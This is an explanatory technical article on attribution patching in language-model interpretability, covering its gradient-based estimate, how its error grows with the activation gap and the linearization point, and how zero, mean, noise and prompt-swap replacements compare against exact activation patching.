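# How the size of an activation change and the point where the gradient is taken affect attribution patching

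## What attribution patching estimates and the choices it leaves open

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. A language model has thousands or millions of internal parts, and researchers often start by looking for the few that matter to a given behaviour. The direct way to find them is to change a part, rerun the model and see what happens to the output, for each part in turn. Attribution patching replaces all those reruns with one calculation from a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes slightly.

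### A prompt pair, a metric and some components

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

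That sentence is the clean input, the prompt that shows the behaviour. The corrupted input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", changes only the giver, so the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023) build their IOI pairs this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replacing the second mention of the giver with the other name. The two prompts have the same length, grammar and opening clause. Nanda explains the reason for matching them so closely in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the method for language models. A model does many things at once on any prompt, such as recognising English and working out that a name should come next. A close pair holds nearly all of these constant, so the remaining differences between the two runs relate to who gave the drink.

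The metric turns the model's output into a single number. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the usual IOI metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. On the corrupted prompt the difference is negative, because the right answer is now "John".

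Attribution patching can use other metrics, such as the log probability of the right answer, but the metric needs a usable gradient. Accuracy doesn't have one, because it jumps from wrong to right and is flat everywhere else. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, can also fail. If the metric is the divergence from the model's own clean output, it is zero on the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and so is every score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference for this reason.

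GPT-2 small is a transformer that carries a vector, called the residual stream, through 12 layers at each token position. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions, and a block of neurons, which works on each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as one head, one neuron, or the whole residual stream at one position. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given prompt. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the same head at two token positions as two components. They also split each head into the query and key vectors, which determine where it attends, and the value vector, which determines what it passes on.

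### The exact measurement: activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect that attribution patching estimates. With the IOI pair it goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations of all components.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean value, let the later layers compute from there, and read off the metric.

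The component's effect is the change in the metric from the second run to the third. If the logit difference is −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and patching one head raises it to −1.5, that head's effect is +2. Zhang and Nanda divide such effects by the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

The first two runs can be reused for every component, but the third must be repeated for each one. Overwriting an activation changes the input to everything after it, and the only way to know the outcome exactly is to compute the rest of the network again. The IOI prompt is 14 tokens long, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 forward passes, and patching each neuron at each position takes about half a million. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter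 model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. These counts are for a single pair of prompts, and researchers generally want an average over many.

### The estimate: gradient times gap

Take one component. Let a be its activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ the replacement activation. The gap is the difference between them, δ = a′ − a. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of this one activation, with the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the exact effect is

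Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and the attribution patching estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a vector that gives the slope of the metric in each coordinate of the activation. The estimate is the sum, over all coordinates, of the slope times the change the patch makes. For example, if an activation has two coordinates with slopes 2 and −1, and the patch changes them by −0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 2 × (−0.6) + (−1) × 0.4 = −1.6, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 1.6.

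This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It takes the slope at the starting point and treats it as constant up to the replacement activation. The estimate would be exact if the metric were linear between the two activations. Otherwise, the error depends on how far apart they are and how much the gradient changes between them.

The saving in computation comes from how software computes gradients. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer toward the input. Training needs the derivatives for the weights, but to reach the weights of an early layer, backpropagation also has to compute the derivatives for the activations of all the layers above it. It normally discards these activation derivatives after using them, but attribution patching keeps them. One backward pass from the metric therefore supplies ∇M(a)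 for every head, every neuron and every position of the residual stream, and one forward pass on each prompt supplies a and a′ for the same components. Each component then requires one subtraction, one multiplication per coordinate and a sum.

Nanda estimated the difference in compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads across 48 layers. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch in coarse blocks and subdivide only the important ones. Even with such shortcuts, patching billions of neurons would probably be impractical.

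Each score includes a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers. An early head, for example, acts partly through later heads that use its result, and the chain rule sums the contributions from all of these paths. The scores therefore estimate the same quantity that activation patching measures exactly, since the later layers also respond to the patch there.

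Because the formula is a sum over coordinates, the score of an attention layer's output equals the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score across the whole prompt equals the sum of its scores at each position. Exact effects may not add up this way. Adding scores across layers can count the same effect twice, because part of the effect estimated for a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8.

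### Noising and denoising

The three steps above describe denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can instead use noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component's clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour.

To write both down, let M_clean(·) be the metric when the model runs on the clean input with the component's activation set to whatever stands in the brackets, and M_corrupted(·) the same for the corrupted input. For noising, the exact effect and its estimate are

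M_clean(a_corrupted) − M_clean(a_clean) ≈ ∇M_clean(a_clean) · (a_corrupted − a_clean)

and for denoising

M_corrupted(a_clean) − M_corrupted(a_corrupted) ≈ ∇M_corrupted(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, which is the clean run for noising and the corrupted run for denoising. The activation gap only changes sign between the two, so any difference in the size of the estimates comes from the gradients. These can differ a good deal because they come from different prompts.

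Nanda's formula uses denoising, while Syed et al. and Kramár et al. use noising. Anyone comparing published scores should check the direction first, because a head that helps with IOI normally gets a positive score under denoising, where the patch restores the right answer, and a negative score under noising, where the patch damages it.

### Where the method came from

The formula predates its use on language models and comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove feature maps, the output channels of an image network's layers. They thought the best way to choose which to remove next was to delete each one in turn and record the change in the loss, the error that training minimises. But this took far too much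 computation, because every round of pruning needed a separate evaluation for each remaining feature map. So they approximated the change to first order. If h is the output of a feature map and C is the loss, setting h to zero changes the loss by about −(∂C/∂h) · h, and they used the absolute value of this as the score. The approximation is attribution patching with the loss as the metric and zero as the replacement activation, which makes the gap −h.

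Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, dropped this first-order term because the gradient of the loss averages to about zero after enough training. It used second derivatives instead. Molchanov and colleagues argued that only the signed average vanishes. The term is still positive or negative on single examples, and its average absolute size reflects how strongly the loss responds to that feature map.

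Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the earlier pruning score to transformers. They multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable ξ, equal to 1 for a head in use and 0 for a deleted one, and measured how sensitive the loss was to ξ. By the chain rule, that sensitivity is the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which they noted is the same as the earlier score. They could compute it for all heads with one forward and one backward pass.

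The pruning score extends to patching if ξ blends two activations instead of switching one off, so that the component outputs ξ · a_clean + (1 − ξ) · a_corrupted. The derivative of the metric with respect to ξ at ξ = 1 is then ∇M_clean(a_clean) · (a_clean − a_corrupted), which is the noising score with its sign reversed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) generalised the pruning score this way in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and pointed out that the result equals attribution patching up to the absolute value.

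Nanda reached the formula while looking for a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute, in a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022. The arithmetic was close to that of the pruning papers, but they used it to find what a network can do without, while Nanda used it to estimate the effect of patching between two matched prompts, which shows which components carry one particular piece of information. Nanda proposed using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring components with activation patching or stricter tests. Researchers still mostly use it this way. According to Zhang and Wang, it has become a standard tool in automated circuit discovery, the search for the subnetwork behind a behaviour, with direct interventions kept for a short list of components.

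Some of this work still takes absolute values, as the pruning papers did, and this affects how to read an average. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because examples with large positive and large negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs, but they define the exact contribution as the absolute value of the average. A head that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half can therefore have a large estimated score and an exact contribution near zero, even if every estimate is perfect.

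### What the user has to choose

Once the prompts and the metric are chosen, the replacement activation a' is still open. It can come from the corrupted prompt, but it can also be zero or the component's average over a dataset. This choice determines the gap between the original and replacement activations, and therefore what the effect measures. If a' comes from the IOI prompt with the names swapped, the effect concerns who gave the drink. If a' is zero, the effect covers everything the component was contributing, including anything unrelated to names.

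The user must also decide what to patch. It could be a neuron, whose activation is a single number, or the residual stream at one position, which in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. The residual stream holds the combined output of all the earlier layers, so patching it changes the contributions of many layers at once. Syed and colleagues score the connections between components rather than whole components, which takes the same three passes.

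The linearization point, the set of activation values at which to take the gradient, affects only the estimate, whereas the choice of component and replacement activation also changes the exact effect. The default is to take the gradient at the original activations of the run being patched, because one backward pass there serves every component. A user can instead take it at the replacement activation, or average the gradients at several points between the two, though this usually requires more computation. Two researchers can therefore use the same prompts, metric, component and replacement and still report different scores.

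## How the error grows with the gap

The gradient can change more between the original activation and its replacement when the gap between them is larger. Taylor's theorem gives the size of the resulting error.

### The error as a formula

Imagine making the patch gradually. Let f(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way across the gap, so f(0) is the unpatched metric and f(1) the patched one. The slope of f at the start is ∇M(a) · δ, which is the attribution patching estimate. The error is the part of the change that this slope misses, f(1) − f(0) − f′(0), and integrating twice gives

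E = Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) f″(t) dt

The second derivative f″(t) is the rate at which the slope is changing at t. It is multiplied by (1 − t) because a change of slope at t affects only the rest of the path, which has length 1 − t.

In terms of the activation, f″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to every pair of activation coordinates. For a neuron it is a single number, and for GPT-2 small's residual stream at one position it has 768 × 768 entries. The product δᵀHδ extracts the curvature along the gap. If H were the same everywhere on the path, the integral would come to exactly ½δᵀHδ. Usually it isn't, so Zhang and Wang split the error in two:

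E = ½ δᵀH(a)δ + Φ

The first term uses only the curvature at the starting point. The remainder Φ collects whatever comes from the curvature changing further along. To limit Φ, they assume that there is a finite number L such that H changes by at most L · t‖δ‖ between a and a + tδ, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the gap. (The size of a change in H here means the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector of length 1.) Putting this into the integral gives

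|Φ| ≤ L‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = L‖δ‖³/6

L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes. It applies to one component, on one prompt, along one gap, so a different replacement activation can have a different L.

For small gaps, the cubic remainder is negligible. Let g be the slope of the metric per unit of length in the direction of the gap, and κ the curvature in that direction. The estimate is g‖δ‖ and its error is about ½κ‖δ‖², so the error relative to the estimate is about κ‖δ‖/(2g). Halving a small gap therefore cuts the absolute error to about a quarter and the relative error to about half. If g is close to zero, the relative error can be large even when the gap is small.

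### A worked example

Attention weights come from a softmax over scores. Nanda points out that if all the scores but one stay fixed, the softmax becomes a sigmoid in the remaining one. If a head attends to only two positions, and z is the score of "Mary" minus the score of the other position, then the weight on "Mary" is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This weight is 98% at z = 4 and 50% at z = 0.

Let this weight be the metric, and take the gradient at z = 4. The sigmoid is saturated there, with a slope of only 0.0177, so small changes in z barely affect its output. The table shows what happens as the patch moves z towards zero.

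| Gap | True drop | Estimate | Error | Error as share of true drop | Curvature term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 22% | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.0118 | 40% | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.035 | 0.0659 | 65% | 0.0341 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.071 | 0.4114 | 85% | 0.1362 |

The small-gap rules hold only for gaps shorter than any in the table. Doubling the gap from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the error by 4.06 and raises the relative error from 2.4% to 4.7%, close to what the theory predicts. Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the error by 4.7, and doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies the error by 6.2.

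The last column, which gives ½κ‖δ‖² with the curvature measured at z = 4, shows why. This term accounts for most of the error at a gap of 0.5 but only a third of it at a gap of 4. The sigmoid is nearly straight at z = 4, and its curvature is more than five times as large around z = 1.3, so the curvature at the starting point underestimates the error over a large gap. The remainder bound covers the difference. For the gap of 4, L is about 0.032, which allows a remainder of up to 0.34, and the actual remainder is 0.275.

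This growth doesn't go on forever, because an attention weight can't fall below zero. From a gap of 4 to a gap of 8, the error only doubles.

### Errors measured in language models

Zhang and Wang measured these errors in seven models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B. The three tasks were IOI, factual completion, and Greater-Than, in which the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a later year. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the two names, and the other prompts by putting a random token in the third position. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

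They ran activation patching on the same components to measure the exact effects, so each error is the difference between an estimate and the exact effect. They patched attention heads in every model and, in some models, also neurons, whole layer outputs or the residual stream.

They report the error in two ways. The median relative error covers all component-prompt pairs, so it describes a typical component. The top-5 relative error is the average absolute error of the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects.

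The two measures can differ widely. For Pythia-410M's attention heads on factual prompts, the median relative error was 4.1%, while the top-5 error was 69%. Most heads barely affect the answer, and attribution patching estimates their small effects well, but it does much worse on the few heads that a researcher is looking for. Across the 14 combinations of model and task, the top-5 error ranged from 7% to 69%.

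This error can move an important head well down the ranking. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated tokens and belongs to the known IOI circuit. Exact patching gave it a score of 0.765, the seventh-largest effect of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave it 0.174, less than a quarter of the true value, and ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang regard this as typical of heads with large clean activations, because swapping the names then produces a large gap.

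A follow-up study, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), also found that four components carried 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. Each component's error was fairly consistent from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts did not remove it. The Taylor formula helps explain why. Reversing a gap flips the sign of the estimate, g‖δ‖, but leaves the leading error, ½κ‖δ‖², unchanged because the gap is squared. So if a component's curvature has the same sign on every prompt, its leading error does too.

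### Two gaps of the same length can have very different errors

In the sigmoid example, a patch could also move z up from 4 to 8. This gap is as long as the one from 4 to 0, and the gradient is taken at the same point. But the true change is now a rise of 0.018 and the estimate is 0.071, so the error is 0.053, about an eighth of the error for the move from 4 to 0.

With more than one coordinate there are more directions to choose from. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, which later layers multiply together, as attention multiplies a weight by a value. Let the metric be M = xy, and start from x = y = 1. Three gaps of the same length, about 1.41, turn out as follows:

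- Moving x alone by 1.41 changes the metric by 1.41, and the estimate is exact.
- Moving both coordinates up by 1 raises the metric by 3, but the estimate is 2.
- Moving x up by 1 and y down by 1 lowers the metric by 1, but the estimate is 0.

The Hessian is the same in all three cases. Its diagonal entries are zero, so the function has no curvature along either coordinate alone, and the error comes entirely from changing both at once.

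Real models are also much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated residual stream vectors from an early layer towards various directions without changing their length, so equal angles meant equal gaps. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far its later activations or its output moved. Measured by KL divergence in the output, sensitivity was up to about 70 times as high in the most sensitive directions as in the least sensitive ones.

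Some of the more sensitive directions carry meaning. The researchers built these by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, rotating an activation towards such a direction generally had more effect than rotating it by the same angle towards a random one. The gap between a clean and a corrupted prompt is the same kind of difference, taken from a single pair, so tests with random vectors may overestimate how much change a model tolerates.

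### Scale

The length of a gap also depends on the units of the activation, so a gap of 5 can be large in one model and small in another. If someone multiplied a component's output by 10 and divided the weights applied to it by 10, the model would behave exactly as before. The gap would be 10 times as long, the second derivatives 100 times smaller and L 1,000 times smaller, so both parts of the error would stay the same.

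Trained models do differ this much. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that, compared layer by layer, the residual stream vectors of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as Llama's. The length also grows with depth within a model, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers.

Nanda argues that a patch to what a component adds to the residual stream is small if it is small relative to the rest of the stream, because each layer of a transformer uses LayerNorm or a close variant to rescale the stream to a standard length before processing it. When the gap is at right angles to the stream, the gradient estimate uses a fixed scaling factor, but the patch makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks it more. The gradient estimate therefore overstates the patch's contribution after normalisation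 by 0.5% if the gap is a tenth as long as the stream, and by 41% if the two are equally long.

Zhang and Wang estimated L for attention heads in two models, using 20 prompts. The median gap was 0.73 in GPT-2 and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B. They measured the curvature at the start, middle and end of each gap and took its fastest change between neighbouring points as their estimate of L. The resulting bound, L‖δ‖³/6, covered the actual remainder in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma, despite Gemma's much longer gaps.

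These percentages measure how often the bound held with an estimated L, not how accurate the approximation was. If the metric is smooth enough, the bound always holds with the true L. Three points along one line give only a lower limit for L, so a failure means that the curvature changed faster somewhere than those points showed. In GPT-2 the failures clustered in the first layer, where the typical L was more than 30 times as large as in the middle of the network. Gemma's curvature varied more evenly across layers. The bound held more often in Gemma, but the remainders were larger, with a median of 0.00035 compared with 0.000018 in GPT-2.

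The comparison still shows that the raw length of the gap is a poor guide to the error. Gemma's typical gap was 6.6 times as long as GPT-2's, which would make the cubic bound nearly 300 times as large if L were the same. But the typical L was about seven times smaller in Gemma. In the study's main runs, the median relative error of attribution patching on attention heads was 7.4% in Gemma and 5.1% in GPT-2, a much smaller relative difference than in gap length.

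### Most of the curvature lies downstream

A neuron passes its input z through an activation function φ, such as GELU, whose second derivative is easy to compute. If the patch replaces z, the estimate should be less reliable where φ curves, so it might be possible to predict the error from the neuron itself.

Zhang and Wang tested this by comparing φ″(z) with the second derivative of the final metric with respect to the same z. Across three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as φ″(z). The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a neuron whose activation function was strongly curved was hardly more likely to have a strongly curved effect on the output. Using φ″(z) to correct the estimates raised the error above 750%, far worse than with no correction.

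The chain rule shows what the neuron's own curvature leaves out. If the metric depends on z through the neuron's output φ(z), then

d²M/dz² = M′ · φ″(z) + M″ · φ′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature appears only in the first term, multiplied by a downstream slope that may be positive, negative or close to zero. The second term comes from everything after the neuron. Part of the mismatch arises because φ″(z) by itself omits the factor M′, so the test is somewhat hard on local methods. A correction that included this factor would do better, but it would still miss the second term.

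Nanda lists five places where a transformer is nonlinear: the softmax in attention, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of attention weights by values, LayerNorm, and the final softmax over the vocabulary. An attention head's output is simply added to the residual stream, but it can then pass through all five on its way to the metric. The typical L in GPT-2 falls steadily from the first layer to the last because later heads have less of the network after them.

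### Where the smoothness assumption fails

The remainder bound requires the metric to have second derivatives all along the gap, and these must not change abruptly. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in most recent language models, meet this requirement. Softmax does too, as does LayerNorm unless its input has almost no variance.

ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, has a kink at zero and is straight everywhere else. Suppose the input is 1 and a patch lowers it to −2. The output falls by 1, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of 3. The curvature term doesn't account for any of this error, because the second derivative is zero at the starting point. The error is zero until the gap reaches 1 and then grows linearly, so neither the square nor the cube of the gap describes it.

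Averaging over nearby points doesn't recover the missing curvature. *SmoothHess* (2023) notes that a ReLU network's Hessian, averaged over random nearby inputs, is still zero because the kinks take up no volume. A common remedy, which *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses, is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, when computing the explanation.

Jumps in a model's output are a worse problem because their size doesn't shrink with the gap. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how a tiny change in the activation can switch one expert for another when the two tie for the last place. The gradient on either side of the switch doesn't include the resulting jump in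 the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) traces errors in gradient-based scores to such switches. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) reports that most of the error remained when curvature was measured at more points, but that holding the choice of experts fixed made the effects easy to predict. All the models in Zhang and Wang's experiments use the same blocks for every token, so their results don't cover this case.

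A model can also satisfy the assumption and still have an L too large to be useful. In the rotation experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that small changes had almost no effect on later layers, but the response rose steeply beyond a certain angle. They found such plateaus in all six models they tested. A gradient taken in the middle of a plateau is close to zero, like the slope of the sigmoid at 4, and doesn't reflect the steep rise farther away.

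*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern along the line between two prompts' activations, taken after the first layer. The output stays nearly constant within a region and changes sharply at its boundary, and the boundaries are sharper in larger models and after more training. The line typically crosses only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neuron gates switch sign along it.

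## Choosing the replacement activation: zero, mean, noise, another prompt or a token swap

The choice of replacement activation changes both the exact effect and the error in estimating it, so the replacement whose effect is easiest to estimate may not answer the researcher's question.

### The gap under each replacement

Suppose a head's activation has two coordinates. The first is 5 on every prompt. The second is 0.3 when John gives the drink and −0.3 when Mary does. On the clean prompt the activation is (5, 0.3), and let the slopes of the metric there be 0.4 and 2. Under noising, the same head gets three different scores:

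| Replacement | Value | Gap | Length of gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (−5, −0.3) | 5.01 | −2.6 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | (5, 0) | (0, −0.3) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Prompt with the giver swapped | (5, −0.3) | (0, −0.6) | 0.6 | −1.2 |

Zero ablation gives the largest score, but 2.0 of the 2.6 comes from the first coordinate, which is the same whoever gave the drink.

Zero ablation sets a′ = 0, so the gap δ = −a is as long as the activation itself, and the estimate is −∇M(a) · a. The pruning scores use the same product of gradient and activation. Whether the model ever produces a zero depends on the component. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for every negative input, but a head outputs zero only if the value vectors in its weighted average cancel in every coordinate.

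Mean ablation sets a′ = ā, the component's average over a dataset, so δ = ā − a. δ contains only what is unusual about this prompt compared with the dataset. An average over IOI sentences therefore keeps whatever those sentences have in common, while an average over general text doesn't. The model may never produce the average. In the example, the second coordinate averages 0 but is always 0.3 or −0.3. Kramár and colleagues leave both zero and mean ablation out of their definition of a component's contribution because the model never produces these values.

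Resample ablation takes the component's activation from another prompt x′, so δ = a(x′) − a(x). The model does produce this activation, but on a different input. A token swap is the special case where x′ differs from x in one token. In GPT-2 and similar models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so activations before the swapped token don't change. Swapping the second "John", the tenth of the 14 tokens in the IOI prompt, therefore leaves δ at exactly zero for the first nine positions, which gives a score of zero to 1,296 of the 2,016 combinations of head and position.

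Researchers can add Gaussian noise directly to an activation. If the noise has standard deviation ν in each of d coordinates, it moves the activation a distance of about ν√d. Researchers can also add the noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and run the model on the result. The replacement activation then comes from an input that corresponds to no text. Zhang and Nanda set ν to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which typically puts a noised embedding at least twice as far from the original as the embedding of another randomly chosen token.

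For the mean, another prompt and zero, a short calculation gives the typical lengths. Let V be the average squared distance between the activation and its mean. If the prompts come independently from one dataset, the average squared gap is

- V for mean ablation,
- 2V for another prompt,
- V + ‖ā‖² for zero ablation.

The mean gives the smallest average squared gap of any fixed vector. An unrelated prompt gives a gap about 1.4 times as long as the mean does, and a closely matched prompt usually gives a shorter one. Zero ablation gives a longer gap than an unrelated prompt only if ‖ā‖² is greater than V, meaning that the constant part of the activation is larger than the part that varies.

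The constant part can be far larger. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares residual stream activations of Gemma 3, an open Google model, at the same position across 3,000 trials. For the middle 90% of pairs, the cosine similarity was between 0.997 and 1.000 and the ratio of lengths was between 0.90 and 1.11. Even at the least similar ends of these ranges, the difference between two trials is about 14% of the activation's length, while zero ablation always changes the activation by 100% of its length. A single head may behave differently, since its output can be large on one prompt and almost zero on the next.

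### Errors by replacement

Zhang and Wang repeated their error measurements with different replacements. They report these median relative errors for attribution patching:

| Model and task | Random token | Another prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first check | 7.4% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | not reported | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | not reported | 4.9% | 13.2% |
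| Pythia-1B | 42.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | not reported | 13.3% | 9.4% |

A random token is a single-token change, but not a matched swap like "Mary" for "John".

Zero ablation has a higher error than using activations from another prompt in four of the five rows. In GPT-2 small the error is 2.7 times as high, but in both Gemma rows and in Pythia-1B the difference is at most 2.2 percentage points. The errors in the first Gemma row are in the order one would expect from the size of the change to the input, with the error for a random token well below the other two.

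Two results do not fit this pattern. In Pythia-410M, zero ablation had the lower error. Zhang and Wang identify this model on IOI as the only setting where the ordinary name swap already moves the activation too far for a Taylor expansion to work well. In Pythia-1B, a single random token produced the highest error in the table. They mark that result as an outlier because it comes from only 320 measurements with unusually large gaps. It is still a warning that a small change to the text can produce a large change inside the model.

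Zhang and Wang did not control for the length of the gap or report its length for each replacement. The higher errors under zero ablation could therefore come from longer gaps, gaps that point in directions where the metric curves more, or both. In Pythia-410M, the zero-ablation gap may even have been the shorter one, since the calculation above shows that this is possible for heads whose output varies a lot between prompts. A controlled test would scale the gaps to a common length without changing their directions, then compare the estimates with exact patching at that length.

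The percentages also have different denominators, because each is relative to the exact effect of its own replacement, and zeroing a head can have a much larger effect than swapping a name. The table doesn't cover mean ablation or noise. Zhang and Wang also swapped whole landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, but they report only absolute errors for that test, which can't be compared with these medians.

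### Ranking components with an unrelated prompt

A researcher who only wants a short list of important components can tolerate large errors if they don't change the ranking. Kramár and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two deliberately mismatched prompts from The Pile, a large collection of training text. They chose a pair on which Pythia-410M still predicted the next token well. The clean prompt is about a festival that might suffer, and the replacement activations come from an unrelated fragment about rules and regulations.

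They then counted how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the components with the largest exact effects. The researcher starts with the component with the largest estimated effect, patches it to measure its exact effect, and works down the list. With perfect estimates, finding the top 100 would take 100 patches. More are needed when attribution patching ranks important components too low. Across Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they found attribution patching only somewhat less effective on the unrelated pair than on closely matched ones.

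This doesn't conflict with the errors that Zhang and Wang measured. If a longer gap made every estimate too small by the same proportion, the errors would grow but the ranking would stay the same. Kramár and colleagues say they did not examine how closely the estimated sizes matched the exact ones. The test also used only one unrelated pair.

From this result they guessed that their findings would carry over to mean and zero ablation, but they didn't test either. Zhang and Wang later found that the estimates often get worse under zero ablation, though sometimes only slightly. Their measurements don't include the rankings under each replacement, so they address only part of the guess.

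An unrelated prompt also makes it harder to choose a metric. The logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, which a matched IOI pair provides. An unrelated prompt may not provide a meaningful alternative answer, and zero, mean and noise replacements don't provide one at all. Kramár and colleagues used the log probability of the clean answer, which doesn't require a wrong answer.

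### Distant prompts also change the exact effect

Kramár and colleagues treat the exact noising effect as the truth. But noising and denoising can give different exact effects, and the disagreement tends to grow as the two prompts become less alike. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all attention heads both ways, using exact patching, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. They found the following values in GPT-2 small:

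| Task and change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one noun changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced by three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The agreement on the last two tasks was even weaker in larger models. The correlation was 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

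The reason is that a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Noising changes the head while everything that bypasses it comes from the clean prompt, and denoising does the reverse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two effects, if both count the clean activation's contribution as positive, is

δᵀH̄δ_B

where δ is the change in what the head adds to the residual stream, δ_B is the change in everything that goes around the head, and H̄ is the average curvature of the metric between the two prompts. This closely resembles ½δᵀHδ, the leading error of attribution patching. A more closely matched pair makes both δ and δ_B smaller, so it tends to reduce the estimate's error and the disagreement between the two exact effects at the same time.

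### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared embedding noise with token replacement under exact patching, so their results concern the effect being estimated, not the accuracy of the gradient. They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the neurons of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the landmark's name. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with token replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

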